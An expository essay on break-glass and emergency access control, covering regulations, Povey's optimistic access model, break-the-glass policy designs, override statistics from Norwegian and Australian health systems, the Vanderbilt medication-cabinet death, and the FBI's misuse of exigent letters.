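The regulation treats emergency access and emergency changes separately. Under *Article 21 Access control* (2024), Springlex's copy of the access rules, firms must grant emergency access only when somebody needs to use it or case by case. They must also limit shared accounts as far as possible and always be able to identify who did what. If the bank were in the EU, it could keep its shared emergency accounts as an exception, but it would need a reliable record of who took the key from the safe.

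Firms must have procedures to document, reassess and approve emergency changes *after* making them. The regulation sets no deadline for these steps and doesn't specify what happens if the approver refuses, although it does require procedures for recovering from changes that go wrong.

The regulation also requires a separate network for administering systems. The stated purpose is to protect against intruders, but engineers could also use this network to reach systems during an outage. A separate route can fail at the same time as the main one, though, as Facebook found.

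### Reviews and deadlines in practice

Norway's health-sector guidance is stricter about each use. Normen's *Access control* (2015) lets organisations allow authorised staff to grant themselves access to a patient's record when necessary. The organisation must document the reason and follow up every case as a *nonconformity*, a departure from the normal rules, even when the doctor was right to open the record. If the patient's life or health is at stake, staff may also open information that the patient has asked to have blocked. Following up every case makes it harder for self-granted access to pass as routine, but each use adds work.

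| Rule or policy | Review after emergency use | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | No specific review, but organisations must examine system activity in general | None |
| NIST AC-2(2), emergency accounts | Not part of this control | The account ends automatically after a period the organisation sets |
| NIST AC-3(10), audited override | Logging required, with review under a separate control | None |
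| EU technical standards under DORA | Assessment and approval of every emergency change | None for the approval |
| Microsoft's guidance | After every use | None for the review; drills at least every 90 days |
| Normen | Follow-up of every case as a nonconformity | None |
| Fordham University's policy | Review of all actions taken | 24 hours |

Only Fordham sets a deadline for the review itself. Its policy, last updated in March 2026, gives the information security department and DevOps (the staff who build and run its software) 24 hours to review everything done under emergency access. Including both should help with the problem of choosing a reviewer, since DevOps staff are likely to understand the commands and security staff are less likely to be reviewing a close colleague.

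But Fordham also requires the security department to confirm that the emergency is real before anyone gets access. This prior approval makes the policy stricter than break-glass access in the usual sense. It would stop an engineer from opening the vault for convenience, but it would also stop her in a real emergency if nobody in the security department answered the phone.

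## Can an override be written into the formal access policy?

The bank's sealed emergency accounts sit outside its access policy. Once the engineer logs in to one, the software treats her like any other administrator, and only the safe, the alarm and a written procedure mark her actions as exceptional. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, object that such accounts make it harder to work out in advance what the policy allows. An auditor who wants to know who can restart the payments database has to read the policy and also find out who can open the safe.

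The alternative is to write the exception into the policy, so that the software can distinguish an override from an ordinary action and attach conditions to it. Povey developed an early version for Unix in 1999.

### Actions that are neither allowed nor forbidden

Povey sorts the actions a user might attempt into three classes. The access rules explicitly allow *legitimate* actions and explicitly forbid *dangerous* ones, because these amount to accidental damage or malice. *Questionable* actions may be proper but need rights the user doesn't normally have. For the bank's engineer, reading the database's status is legitimate, changing a setting is questionable, and destroying the backups is dangerous.

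Povey calls most systems pessimistic because they refuse everything that isn't legitimate. Under *optimistic* access control, the system automatically grants and logs questionable actions, and an administrator later decides whether they were reasonable. If they weren't, the administrator repairs the damage and can warn or punish the user or withdraw the privilege.

Anyone who steals the engineer's login also gets this access, so Povey required a way to repair the effects of every questionable action.

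### Well-formed and partially-formed transactions

Povey started from a 1987 model by David Clark and David Wilson, who argued that commercial systems mainly need to keep data correct, whereas military systems mainly need to keep it secret. Their *well-formed transaction* lets a user change data only in ways that keep it valid. For example, a transfer program that takes £100 from one account and adds £100 to another leaves the total unchanged, whoever runs it. A clerk can run the program but can't type in a new balance.

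A *partially-formed transaction* lacks that guarantee and may leave the data invalid, but it comes with a compensating action that makes the data valid again. Let *V*(*s*) mean that the data in state *s* is valid. An operation *T* is well-formed if *V*(*s*) implies *V*(*T*(*s*)). It is partially-formed if *V*(*T*(*s*)) can fail but there is a compensating operation *C* such that *V*(*C*(*T*(*s*))) holds. *C* doesn't have to restore *s* exactly. For example, when a shop refunds a mistaken card charge, the customer's statement shows both the charge and the refund, and the balance is correct.

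Povey gives seven rules for partially-formed transactions.

| Povey's rule, in plain words | At the bank |
|---|---|
| A check can establish whether the protected data is valid | A program tests whether the database settings are within safe limits |
| Somebody certifies that each operation has a compensating operation | An administrator has tested restoring the old settings file |
| The system runs only operations certified in this way | The engineer can edit the settings file but can't send a payment |
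| Users can run only the operations they have authorisation for | On-call engineers can edit the file and tellers can't |
| The system authenticates each user | She logs in under her own name |
| Each operation records how to reconstruct and reverse it, in a log that users can add to but not alter | The log holds the old settings, the new ones and her name |
| Only an administrator can authorise users | She can't extend the right to a colleague |

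Suppose that at 3 a.m. an engineer raises the limit on open connections from 500 to 800 and restarts the database, and card payments resume. At 9 a.m. an administrator reads the log and keeps the new limit if it was sensible. Otherwise, the administrator restores the limit to 500 and restarts the database again. The engineer could make the change without reaching anyone by phone, and she never had the right to alter payments.

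The rules still require somebody to prepare each operation beforehand, although Povey's complaint about existing systems was that administrators can't foresee every need. His partial answer is that it can be easier to certify that an operation is reversible than that it is correct. If the system saves a copy of a file before each edit, it can reverse any edit, so the administrator has to foresee which files people might need to change, but not why.

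Povey built a prototype called *tudo* that does this. It intercepts a program's requests to the operating system, copies each file before the user changes it, and can later roll back the whole session. It can also reverse a deletion, though Povey advised relying on ordinary backups for that because the copies would fill the disk. The prototype covered only files. In the printer example, the employee edits the configuration file through tudo and restarts the printer software with an ordinary command, so at the bank tudo could have reversed the new setting but not the restart. (Restoring the old setting wouldn't reconnect anyone whom the restart had cut off.)

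### A third answer besides yes and no

Later designs ask the user to decide whether to override. Many organisations use role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to roles such as nurse or on-call engineer and assigns people to them. An access check normally returns grant or deny. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third result, "break the glass", for people who lack a permission but may override the refusal. They describe its introduction at a Portuguese healthcare institution, where the law restricts genetic information to a small group of professionals. David Chadwick (2009) reported in a mailing-list message, *Break the Glass policies*, that doctors in live hospital trials declined the override just under half the time.

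An override usually carries *obligations*, which are things the system must do whenever it grants the access. Typical ones are recording a reason and sending an alert. Ferreira and Lenzini (2016), in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation*, write BTG(*p*) for the right to break the glass on a permission *p*. With obligations added, a policy for the bank's on-call engineers could be three lines long:

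```
OnCall:  read(status)
OnCall:  BTG(edit(settings))      reason, log, alert, review
OnCall:  BTG(restart(database))   reason, log, alert, review
```

This policy lets on-call engineers read the database's status at any time. They may edit the settings or restart the database only by overriding a refusal, and each time the system must record a reason, log the action, alert the security team and open a review. No line mentions the backups, so an on-call engineer can't delete them even by override.

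The engineer always asks for the ordinary permission, such as edit(settings). The system then works through three cases:

1. If she has the permission, it permits the action.
2. If she lacks it but has the matching BTG right, it warns her and offers the override. It permits the action if she accepts and it can meet the obligations.
3. In every other case, it denies the action.

The condition about obligations in the second case comes from Brucker and Petritsch, who treat a request as denied if the system can't meet every obligation. This prevents unlogged overrides, but it can bring back the 3 a.m. problem. If the reason screen, the log and the alert each have a 95% chance of working during an outage, and fail independently, all three work only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. The bank could reduce these denials by letting the system store the alert locally and send it later.

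A review is a different sort of obligation because nobody can complete it until after the access. Software can open a case and send reminders. It could also suspend the engineer's right to override until somebody closes the case, but it can't make the reviewer read the log carefully.

### Who else gets through the broken glass?

In the 2009 model from Ferreira and colleagues, the glass stays broken until the system resets it, as on a real fire alarm. Ferreira and Lenzini criticise this because other people with the same role can then get in without any obligations. If the bank's engineer breaks the glass at 3:00 and it resets at 3:30, a thief using another on-call engineer's account at 3:10 can get in without giving a reason or setting off a new alert. In their version, the glass does not stay broken, so each user has to accept the consequences personally.

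The drawback is that users are prompted repeatedly. Brucker and Petritsch think a user should have to break the glass only once, and an engineer typing twenty commands in a crisis would surely prefer that. The bank could get most of both benefits by limiting each override to one person and one incident.

A policy can also grant the right to override too broadly. Ferreira and Lenzini describe a doctor who is travelling when his patient urgently needs to discuss a blood test. If the policy gives his substitute a permanent right to break the glass on the result, the substitute can read it at any time. They would instead let an assistant break the glass to give the substitute the right to read it. The assistant can't read the result, and the substitute can read it only after the assistant acts. This helps only if someone can reach the assistant.

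Brucker and Petritsch handle the same problem with *emergency levels*, policies that allow everything the regular policy allows and more, so activating one never removes a right that somebody already had. In their example, the regular policy lets only patients update or delete their own medical records, and a low emergency level lets every user read any record. A level applies only while it is active, and a separate policy sets out who may activate it. The software tries the regular policy first and then the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy, so the user gets the obligations of the mildest level that permits the action.

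Two levels, such as one for floods and one for cyberattacks, can be equally close to the regular policy. If both permit a request but carry different obligations, the choice between them depends on how the software is written. The bank would want to decide in advance which level takes precedence and who may activate a level at night. If only a manager can, the engineer again has to wait for one to answer the phone.

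An exception written into the policy can also be checked mathematically. *Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) defines an override for networked medical devices as a "meta-policy" on top of existing access rules, and formally verifies that the combined rules still meet the original goals and give wider access during an emergency. The bank could use similar methods to check that no override by an on-call engineer reaches the backups. Such a proof would show what the rules permit, but not whether a particular engineer had a good reason for an override.

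### Limiting what an override can reach

Some prohibitions should hold in any emergency. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Controls* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) separates *core* prohibitions, which prevent disaster, from *ancillary* ones, which only make it harder for an attacker to violate a core prohibition. The system always enforces core prohibitions, but it enforces ancillary ones only past a threshold that depends on the user's history, how far the organisation trusts the user, and what other countermeasures are available.

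At the bank, the ban on destroying every backup might be a core prohibition. The ban on changing database settings would be ancillary, and the system could relax it for an engineer with a clean record. But if one of those settings controls where the backups go, the engineer could change it and leave the bank with no usable backups after a few weeks. The bank therefore has to check what people can do by combining permitted actions, as well as each action separately.

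*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) limits emergency access to medical records by inferring the kind of emergency. Devices measure vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and fixed rules turn the measurements into one or more emergency states, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen). A table links each state to the labels of relevant past episodes of care, so the doctor doesn't request a particular record. A separate authority then signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and an expiry time. The records system releases only episodes that carry at least one of those labels.

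Muslim and Grégoire tested this on synthetic records in six simulated emergencies. In the trauma case, the system released 110 of 500 record items and withheld the rest (78%). In the hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) case, it withheld 95.5% of 1,000 items.

That is a big reduction, but the test measured how much the system withheld, not whether a doctor would have had enough to treat the patient. The table that selected the records also defined which ones counted as relevant, so the test couldn't reveal a missing link in the table. One matching label releases a whole episode, even if it also carries a more sensitive label. A patient whose measurements fit none of the predefined states gets no emergency disclosure, whatever the doctor suspects.

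In the framework, an automatic rule approves each disclosure beforehand, so it is closer to prior approval than to ordinary break-glass access. The devices, the authority and the records system must all be working and trustworthy. A bank could copy the idea by letting the engineer edit settings only while its monitoring system shows that the database is down. That would stop casual misuse, but a thief could get around it by crashing the database on purpose.

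An emergency can be a reason to reduce rights. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who logs in from an ambulance over unsecured Wi-Fi with only a smartcard, because stronger checks would delay care. An attacker who hijacked the session would have all the doctor's rights. The paper's software computes sets of restrictions that keep essential operations available, such as opening the patient's profile, and switch off others, such as managing appointments. Administrators can choose a set in advance for each recurring situation. The method handled six modelled scenarios in healthcare and industrial control, and its results depend on people's estimates of risk and importance.

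### What nobody can undo

Povey's guarantee depends on the compensating action working, and many actions don't have a good one. He thought financial systems needed well-formed transactions because the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits of optimism. He thought the optimistic approach might suit time-critical work such as health care. That makes sense for edits to medical records, which a hospital can reverse, but hospitals mostly use break-glass access to read records, and a read can't be reversed.

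The rules require a compensating operation for any data that an action modifies. Reading a file modifies nothing, so a disclosure passes the test automatically, even though nobody can make the reader forget a patient's HIV result. Povey's model inherits this gap from Clark and Wilson, who were concerned with the correctness of data rather than its secrecy.

Payments are a little easier to reverse. A bank that has sent money abroad can ask for it back, but whether it succeeds depends on the receiving bank and on whether the money is still there. Povey acknowledged that compensation for actions across a network was "not clear cut" and left it to future work. Physical acts can be harder to reverse, since no later command can remove a drug from a patient's body. The same limit will apply to any AI system that can send money or run equipment.

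Even a reversible change can do lasting harm before somebody reverses it. Povey's example is a user who loosens the permissions on the password file. An administrator can restore them the next morning, but can't be sure what the user did in the meantime, and the user can say it was an accident. At the bank, a thief might change a setting so that the database accepts logins without a password, then copy the customer list through an ordinary connection that the override log doesn't cover. Restoring the setting stops further theft, but the thief still has the list. Povey suggested requiring users to undo any loosened permissions before their session ends, or the system would roll back everything they did. That limits the exposure to one session but reduces flexibility.

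In the earlier comparison of harms, with one thief in a thousand requests, the bank could tolerate a harm *H* from a bad grant of up to 999 times *D*, the damage from a wrong refusal. Reversal can raise that limit. Suppose reviewers catch a fraction *q* of bad overrides in time, and reversal then removes a fraction *r* of the harm. Ignoring repair costs, the average harm from a bad override falls to *H*(1 − *qr*). With *r* = 0.9 and perfect review, the limit on *H* rises to 9,990 times *D*. If reviewers catch only half the bad overrides, it is about 1,816 times *D*. For a disclosure, *r* is close to zero, so the limit stays near 999 times *D* however good the review is, unless fear of discovery deters some thieves.

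### Rare overrides, honest users and a safe log

Povey explicitly assumed that questionable actions would be infrequent and that users could generally be trusted. If overrides are common, reviewing them soon takes a lot of staff time. For example, if the bank had 100 overrides a week and each took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 25 hours a week.

Trust matters because a later review does little to deter somebody who plans to be gone by then. Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, endorsed a related proposal to let staff share files freely and audit the results. The argument for it was that people who can't share files officially find other ways, which usually offer less confidentiality and worse records. Schneier gave Wikipedia as an example, but its editors can restore the previous version of a vandalised page, whereas a company can't undo a leak.

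The log also has to be safe from the person using the override. Povey kept tudo's log in a protected area and made the programs tudo was monitoring stop if someone killed it. He also worried that a user might fill the disk to prevent logging, so tudo aborts the session and rolls it back when space runs low. It makes an exception for clean-up tasks, because otherwise a full disk could lock out the person trying to clear it. Administrators still have to block other routes explicitly, such as direct access to the raw disk.

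The bank can protect its log more easily with a narrow override than with a sealed account. An engineer who can only edit settings and restart the database can't delete log entries, as long as none of those settings controls logging. Someone using a sealed account with full administrator rights may well be able to delete them, so the log needs to be stored where that account can't reach it.

Cryptographers have tried to do without a trusted log. *Break-glass encryption*, which Scafuro defined in 2019, lets someone open encrypted cloud data once in an emergency without the usual key. According to *Advanced encryption schemes in multi-tier heterogeneous internet of things*, anyone can detect that the data was opened without relying on a trusted third party. A patient could then discover that somebody had opened her records even if the storage company had erased its logs, but only after that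 person had read them.

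## How often are overrides used, and do they stay exceptional?

Povey based the design on the assumption that people would seldom need to exceed their normal rights. Norwegian hospitals are a good place to test this, because their record systems log each exception and researchers have counted them.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff's uses of exceptions were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, extended this work and covered eight hospitals in Central Norway.

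Norwegian hospitals commonly have two exception paths. *Actualisation* lets staff who give a reason open the record of a patient the software hasn't linked to their work. It exists for unforeseen but legitimate needs that the access rules don't cover. *Emergency access* opens more of the record and is for real emergencies. Hospitals are supposed to follow up each emergency use.

*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis, reports Røstad's finding that staff at the eight hospitals used actualisation 54,096 times and emergency access 67 times in one month. About one override in 800 therefore used emergency access.

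### Seventeen per cent of what?

Hystad reports the 54,096 uses as 17% of all record accesses and the 67 emergency uses as 0.07%, but these percentages can't both be shares of the same total. If 54,096 is 17%, there were about 318,000 accesses, and 67 is 0.02% of them. If 67 is 0.07%, there were about 96,000 accesses, and 54,096 is 57% of them.

Later papers cite the Norwegian work for a different claim, that staff used exceptions on roughly half of patients' records, which fits the smaller total. The most likely explanation is that the 17% is a share of accesses and the 0.07% is a share of the patients whose records somebody opened that month. Both could be true of the same month because staff open one patient's record many times. The figure of 54,096 may also count patients instead of uses, in which case there were more uses than that.

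Staff used the exception 17% of the time, but the chance that someone had opened a given patient's record that way was closer to 50%.

The pattern was similar at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened to read or write. A third of the people who used it most didn't deliberately choose which reason to give. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called it irritating and the other half said you get used to it.

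### Mostly paperwork

The most detailed breakdown comes from Sørlandet, a hospital trust in southern Norway. In October 2012 it changed its record system so that access depended on decisions about a patient's care, such as an admission or a planned appointment, as well as on where the employee worked. The new rules were supposed to fit clinical work better. Hystad obtained the exception logs for August and September 2013, most of a year after the change. They contain 33,577 overrides.

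| Reason that staff selected | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 30% |
| Enquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 | 20% |
| Finishing work on a case | 4,844 | 14% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers and insurers | 4,375 | 13% |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9% |
| Seven other reasons | 4,323 | 13% |
| Emergency access | 180 | 0.5% |

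The people who used overrides most were often not clinicians. Based on Hystad's averages for each job, the trust's 588 secretaries made about 11,700 of these overrides (35%), while its 730 doctors made about 5,400 (16%). Many of the overrides therefore came from people answering letters, closing files and checking records after the patient had gone home.

The table shows the reasons staff selected, which aren't always the real ones. Users of the system told Hystad that it was easy to pick the wrong reason and that some real reasons weren't on the list. Staff may well have used "Quality assurance" as a catch-all.

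Normalization would mean that exceptions became common over time. These counts show only that exceptions were common, because none covers a single hospital over several years. The new rules at Sørlandet might even have reduced the number of exceptions, but nobody can tell without a count from before October 2012.

Emergency access stayed rare while a milder exception was available. The eight hospitals in Central Norway had 67 emergency uses in a month and Sørlandet had about 90. Eight hospitals can follow up 67 cases, but not 54,096. Ten improper uses would probably stand out among the 67, but would look like routine uses among the 54,096.

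Researchers sometimes assume that overrides are much rarer than they were in the Norwegian hospitals. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) simulated a year of hospital logs to test software for spotting misuse. Of 281,886 simulated accesses, 7,647 (2.7%) were legitimate but abnormal accesses of the break-the-glass kind. The real Norwegian share was around six times as high, so software that does well on the simulation could struggle in similar hospitals.

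### Australia's emergency button

My Health Record is Australia's online summary of a patient's health information, and about nine in ten Australians have one. By default, any registered provider involved in a patient's care can open it. Patients can restrict access by setting a code for the whole record or for particular documents. A provider can override those restrictions with an emergency function, which the law reserves for serious threats to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety.

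When Australia's national audit office (ANAO) examined the system in 2019, monthly use of the emergency function had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Over those months the government was moving the system from opt-in to opt-out, and the added records and users would produce more emergency uses even if nobody's habits changed. Emergency uses were about 0.1% of all accesses in March 2019, but ANAO doesn't give the rate for July 2018. In 2022 there were 6,557 emergency uses, or about 546 a month, according to *Handling of personal information* (2024), a report from the country's privacy regulator, OAIC.

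So the Australian override was rare, at least compared with Norway's. But only 8.2% of the uses that ANAO examined involved a record with any access restrictions. In the rest, the provider could have opened the record without the override.

This is better evidence of confusion than of snooping. On an unrestricted record, the emergency function shows a treating provider nothing they couldn't already see. Using it also alerts the agency that runs the system, which then asks for a written explanation, so someone without good cause to look would do better to use ordinary access. ANAO took the figure as a sign that providers needed more training. Some may have thought the button was for any patient in an emergency, or may have pressed it just in case.

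But some providers never answered the agency's questions, and some answers suggested a possible breach of the law. At the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

The 8.2% measures only how often there was a restriction to override, not how many emergencies were real. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might press the button on an unrestricted record, and a curious colleague might press it on a restricted one.

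Even 8.2% is more than fifty times the rate that providers would have produced by pressing the button on patients at random, because patients had restricted only 27,215 records with a code, about 0.1% of the total. Some providers were clearly using the button because the ordinary route had failed.

The agency could prevent most of the needless uses by showing the button only when there is a restriction to override. But every provider who saw the button would then know that the patient had hidden something, and some patients would want to keep that fact private too.

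### How an exception becomes routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up after launch in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Engineers first treated the damage as a surprise, then as something they understood, and eventually as an acceptable risk. In 1985 NASA placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people in an organisation get so used to departing from a standard that they no longer see it as a departure.

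In Vaughan's account, the people she studied mostly followed procedure and believed that each decision was sound, whereas the popular version blames reckless managers who broke the rules. Similarly, a secretary who selects "quality assurance" for the twentieth time in two months probably doesn't think of it as an override.

The comparison is imperfect because the engineers were wrong to accept the damaged seals, which were a warning about the rocket, while most of the Norwegian overrides were probably proper. Those overrides revealed a fault in the access rules. Frequent overrides can mean that staff have become careless or that the rules are bad, and a reviewer can't tell which from the count alone.

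A simple calculation shows why people keep choosing the override. Suppose the normal route takes *n* minutes, the override takes *o* minutes, and there is a chance *q* that somebody later asks for an explanation, which takes *s* minutes to give. The override is quicker on average whenever *o* + *qs* < *n*.

At the bank, suppose approval takes 20 minutes, an override takes one, and explaining an override to a reviewer takes an hour. If reviewers question one override in 50, an override takes an average of 1 + 60/50 = 2.2 minutes. They would have to question nearly a third of overrides before approval became quicker on average. Few people work this out, and many will follow a rule because it is the rule, but an engineer with a queue of work will notice that overrides are much faster.

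Four things push an exception towards routine use: the normal rules don't fit the work, the override takes little effort, nothing happens to people who use it, and their colleagues use it too.

*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's Auditor General (Riksrevisjonen) on four large hospital trusts, provides evidence for most of these. In spring 2014 the auditors watched staff use the record systems in four departments at each trust. Staff told them that the preset reasons for an override didn't suit their work. The systems also accepted any word or character as a reason, even a full stop. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs for misuse on its own initiative.

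Staff also knew little about the difference between normal, actualised and emergency access. One nurse and the managers of her section and department didn't know that she could use actualisation. Two of the four trusts didn't use emergency access. In one part of Oslo University Hospital, actualisation gave staff almost as much access as an emergency override would have, so they had little need for the override.

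When one employee at the University Hospital of North Norway used the override, called "actualising" a record, other staff could open that record through their normal access for the next 24 hours, even if they worked in unrelated fields. This was a version of the shared override access that Ferreira and Lenzini criticised. The other staff didn't have to give a reason, and their accesses would appear in the log as normal use, so a count of overrides at the hospital would miss them.

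The evidence for the influence of colleagues is weaker. Colleagues matter in the arithmetic because a new employee can't know *q* and has to guess it from what other people do. If everybody on the ward overrides and nobody has ever had to explain, the natural guess is that *q* is zero. The heavy users at Rikshospitalet who said you get used to it are consistent with this, but 17 interviews can't separate the influence of colleagues from the effect of repetition.

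The same arithmetic suggests that, of the bank's two kinds of break-glass access, the override built into the access policy is much more likely to become a habit than the sealed emergency account. To use the sealed account, an engineer has to fetch a key from a safe and set off an alarm, so *o* and *q* are both high and there is little temptation to use it for convenience. The policy override is one click away during ordinary work, like the Norwegian button.

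### A medicine cabinet in Nashville

Most of the overrides described so far gave access to records. In December 2017, a routine kind of override at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ended in a death. Federal inspectors described the case in a 2018 report for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that oversees hospital standards for its insurance programmes.

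A doctor had ordered a sedative called Versed for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. The hospital kept medicines in electronic cabinets, which normally offer a nurse only the drugs ordered for that patient. The nurse typed "VE" and didn't find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, which searched a much longer list, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died the next day.

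Like most of the Australian emergency accesses, this override wasn't necessary. The right drug was in the cabinet under another name, so the normal route only looked blocked. The override then removed the filter that would have kept vecuronium off the screen.

Accounts differ on whether overriding had become normal at the hospital. The nurse told Tennessee's nursing board in 2021 that staff had to use overrides every day because of technical problems with the cabinets. A hospital official responsible for medication safety later testified that the hospital had fixed those problems weeks before the death. In 2022 a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide.

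If the nurse was right about daily use, the override warning probably had little effect by then. But she also missed the warning on the vial, and nobody monitored the patient after the injection. One case isn't enough to tell whether a rarer override would have made her stop and read the name.

The case shows that the risk of an override depends heavily on what it gives access to. A secretary who overrides by habit opens one more record, while a nurse who does so can take out any drug on the longer list, and nobody can reverse the injection afterwards. An organisation could reasonably allow frequent overrides for records and still require a second person for drugs, at least for those that can kill within minutes.

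### Turning exceptions into rules

Røstad and Edsberg treated the exception log as a list of missing rules. Where staff had written an informative reason, it gave the researchers a starting point for working out how to meet the same need without an exception. Hystad lists six needs that Røstad found in the logs:

- handling a referral from another doctor
- passing information to another hospital or clinician who asks for it
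- answering a question from the patient or a relative
- releasing information to insurers, lawyers or complaints bodies
- seeing patients at an outpatient clinic
- treating a patient who is on the ward but whom the administrative system hasn't registered correctly

The last of these calls for someone to register the patient properly, not for a new access rule. The others are predictable parts of hospital work, and one could write a rule for each.

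A hospital can respond to such a list by adding the needs to the menu of override reasons or by making the software open the record automatically. Adding them to the menu makes the log more informative, but staff still have to override just as often. Sørlandet's menu included several of the needs Røstad identified: enquiries from clinicians, enquiries from patients and relatives, and documents for outside bodies. Together these made up 44% of the overrides in 2013.

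The system also had automatic rules that opened a record without an override if, for example, the patient was on the employee's ward, had an appointment there or was on the operating list. Hystad asked a panel of users to rank the main problems with the system over several rounds of questionnaires. The panel ranked the shortage of automatic rules first, the shortage of suitable override reasons second, and the feeling of doing something illegal or being under suspicion ninth out of ten. Panel members agreed only weakly on the order (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the ranking is a rough guide.

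The drawback of an automatic rule is wider ordinary access. Suppose a secretary needs a record once, two weeks after the patient went home, to finish a letter. An override gives one person access for a day. A rule that keeps the record open to all 40 people on the ward for 30 days after discharge creates 40 × 30 = 1,200 person-days of access. During that time, nobody has to give a reason for opening the record, and none of this access appears in the exception log.

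Some hospitals have made this trade. Sørlandet gave staff wider access than it had first intended, partly because they complained that using exceptions so often was cumbersome. The 33,577 overrides came after the trust had loosened its rules. The trusts that Riksrevisjonen examined kept records open under normal access for between 14 and 60 days after discharge or the last consultation. One psychiatric department in Oslo had no time limit because, staff said, they had no right to use actualisation. At St Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, physiotherapists, pharmacists and nutritionists who treated physical illness had ordinary access to psychiatric and addiction records.

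People with wide access can still lack the access they need. Hystad cites a 2008 survey in which 26.5% of 395 health workers said that missing access had stopped them from doing parts of their job. In a 2011 survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 52% agreed at least slightly that they could open information about patients they had no responsibility for. The surveys covered different people, but one hospital could well have both problems, because a rule based on someone's department can be too wide for most of their patients and too narrow for the rest.

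A narrow rule can give staff the document they need without exposing much else. At the trust Hystad studied, a psychiatric department could refer a patient to a department for physical illness, but the doctor who received the referral couldn't open the document attached to it. Staff got round this by also sending the document to the receiving department's task list, which triggered an automatic rule, but somebody had to remember to do it. The trust could have opened that whole category of psychiatric documents to the other departments, but Hystad recommended a rule that would open only the document attached to the referral and keep the rest of the psychiatric record closed.

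At the bank, the limited repair operation described earlier is the equivalent of a narrow rule, and it would let on-call engineers make repairs without the override. Standing administrator rights would too, but at much greater risk. An action that is rare and could do great harm, such as restoring the whole payments system from backup, is probably better left to the override, because each use still gets somebody's attention.

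This is also why the number of overrides is a poor target by itself. A hospital could cut it to zero by letting every employee open every record. To tell whether things are improving, a manager also needs a second measure, such as how many people can open a typical record without giving a reason.

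## How have emergency and elevated paths been abused?

Most of the overrides in Norway and Australia look honest, even when they were unnecessary. Abuse usually involves a lie or a theft. Someone can invent an emergency, impersonate a person with access, or steal the tool that grants it. They can also take more than a real emergency requires.

### The FBI's exigent letters

American law generally forbids telephone companies to give customers' records to the government. One exception is the national security letter, a written demand the FBI can use in terrorism and espionage investigations. A senior official has to certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation, and in the early 2000s FBI policy required four people, including a lawyer, to approve each letter. The law also had a break-glass clause, which let a company volunteer records if it reasonably believed somebody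 was in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

From 2002 to 2006, FBI staff bypassed both routes with "exigent", or urgent, letters. In a typical letter, they asked for records at once and said that subpoenas had already gone to federal prosecutors, who would serve them as soon as possible. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, traced the practice to the FBI's New York office, where a phone company's analyst worked alongside agents investigating the September 11 attacks. The FBI sent the first letters in November 2002 and later served the promised subpoenas.

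In 2003 the practice spread to a new unit at FBI headquarters, the Communications Analysis Unit. Its staff had no authority to sign national security letters because it was a support unit. Employees of three phone companies worked in its office and had direct access to their companies' databases. The unit issued 70 exigent letters in 2003, 323 in 2004, 294 in 2005 and 35 in 2006. It used these 722 letters to request records on more than 2,000 phone numbers.

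The number of letters alone would not have revealed the abuse, since the 2004 figure is about six a week and the FBI was dealing with hundreds of threats a year. But Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that many of the letters involved no emergency, and that in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. Staff who had signed the letters said that they thought somebody else had reviewed them, that they had inherited the practice, or that the phone companies accepted it. Sometimes the companies' employees drafted the letters and gave them to the FBI to sign.

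After a while, staff often skipped the letter too. They asked for records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by phone, in person or on Post-it notes. In a "sneak peek", a phone company employee looked up a number and described the records, or let an agent read the screen. One senior official said it was like "having the ATM in your living room".

The FBI also used the unit's contacts in investigations that had nothing to do with saving lives. In three inquiries into leaks to the press, it sought reporters' phone records without the Attorney General's approval, which its rules required. It got the records in two of those inquiries, and one set stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

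Some of the emergencies were real, and Fine said that the FBI had used records obtained in these ways to assess some of the most serious terrorist threats of the period. But many requests gave no date range, so the companies handed over records covering longer periods than a national security letter would have covered. The FBI loaded many of these records into databases that authorised staff across the government could search.

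FBI lawyers learned of the exigent letters in late 2004 and let them continue. In 2006, after the Inspector General had started asking questions, officials tried to cover the old requests with 11 "blanket" national security letters. The law does not allow national security letters to be issued after the fact, and officials did not mention in any of the 11 that the FBI already had the records. In a sample of 37 applications to the court that approves national security surveillance, four sworn declarations attributed phone information to national security letters when it had come from exigent letters or informal requests.

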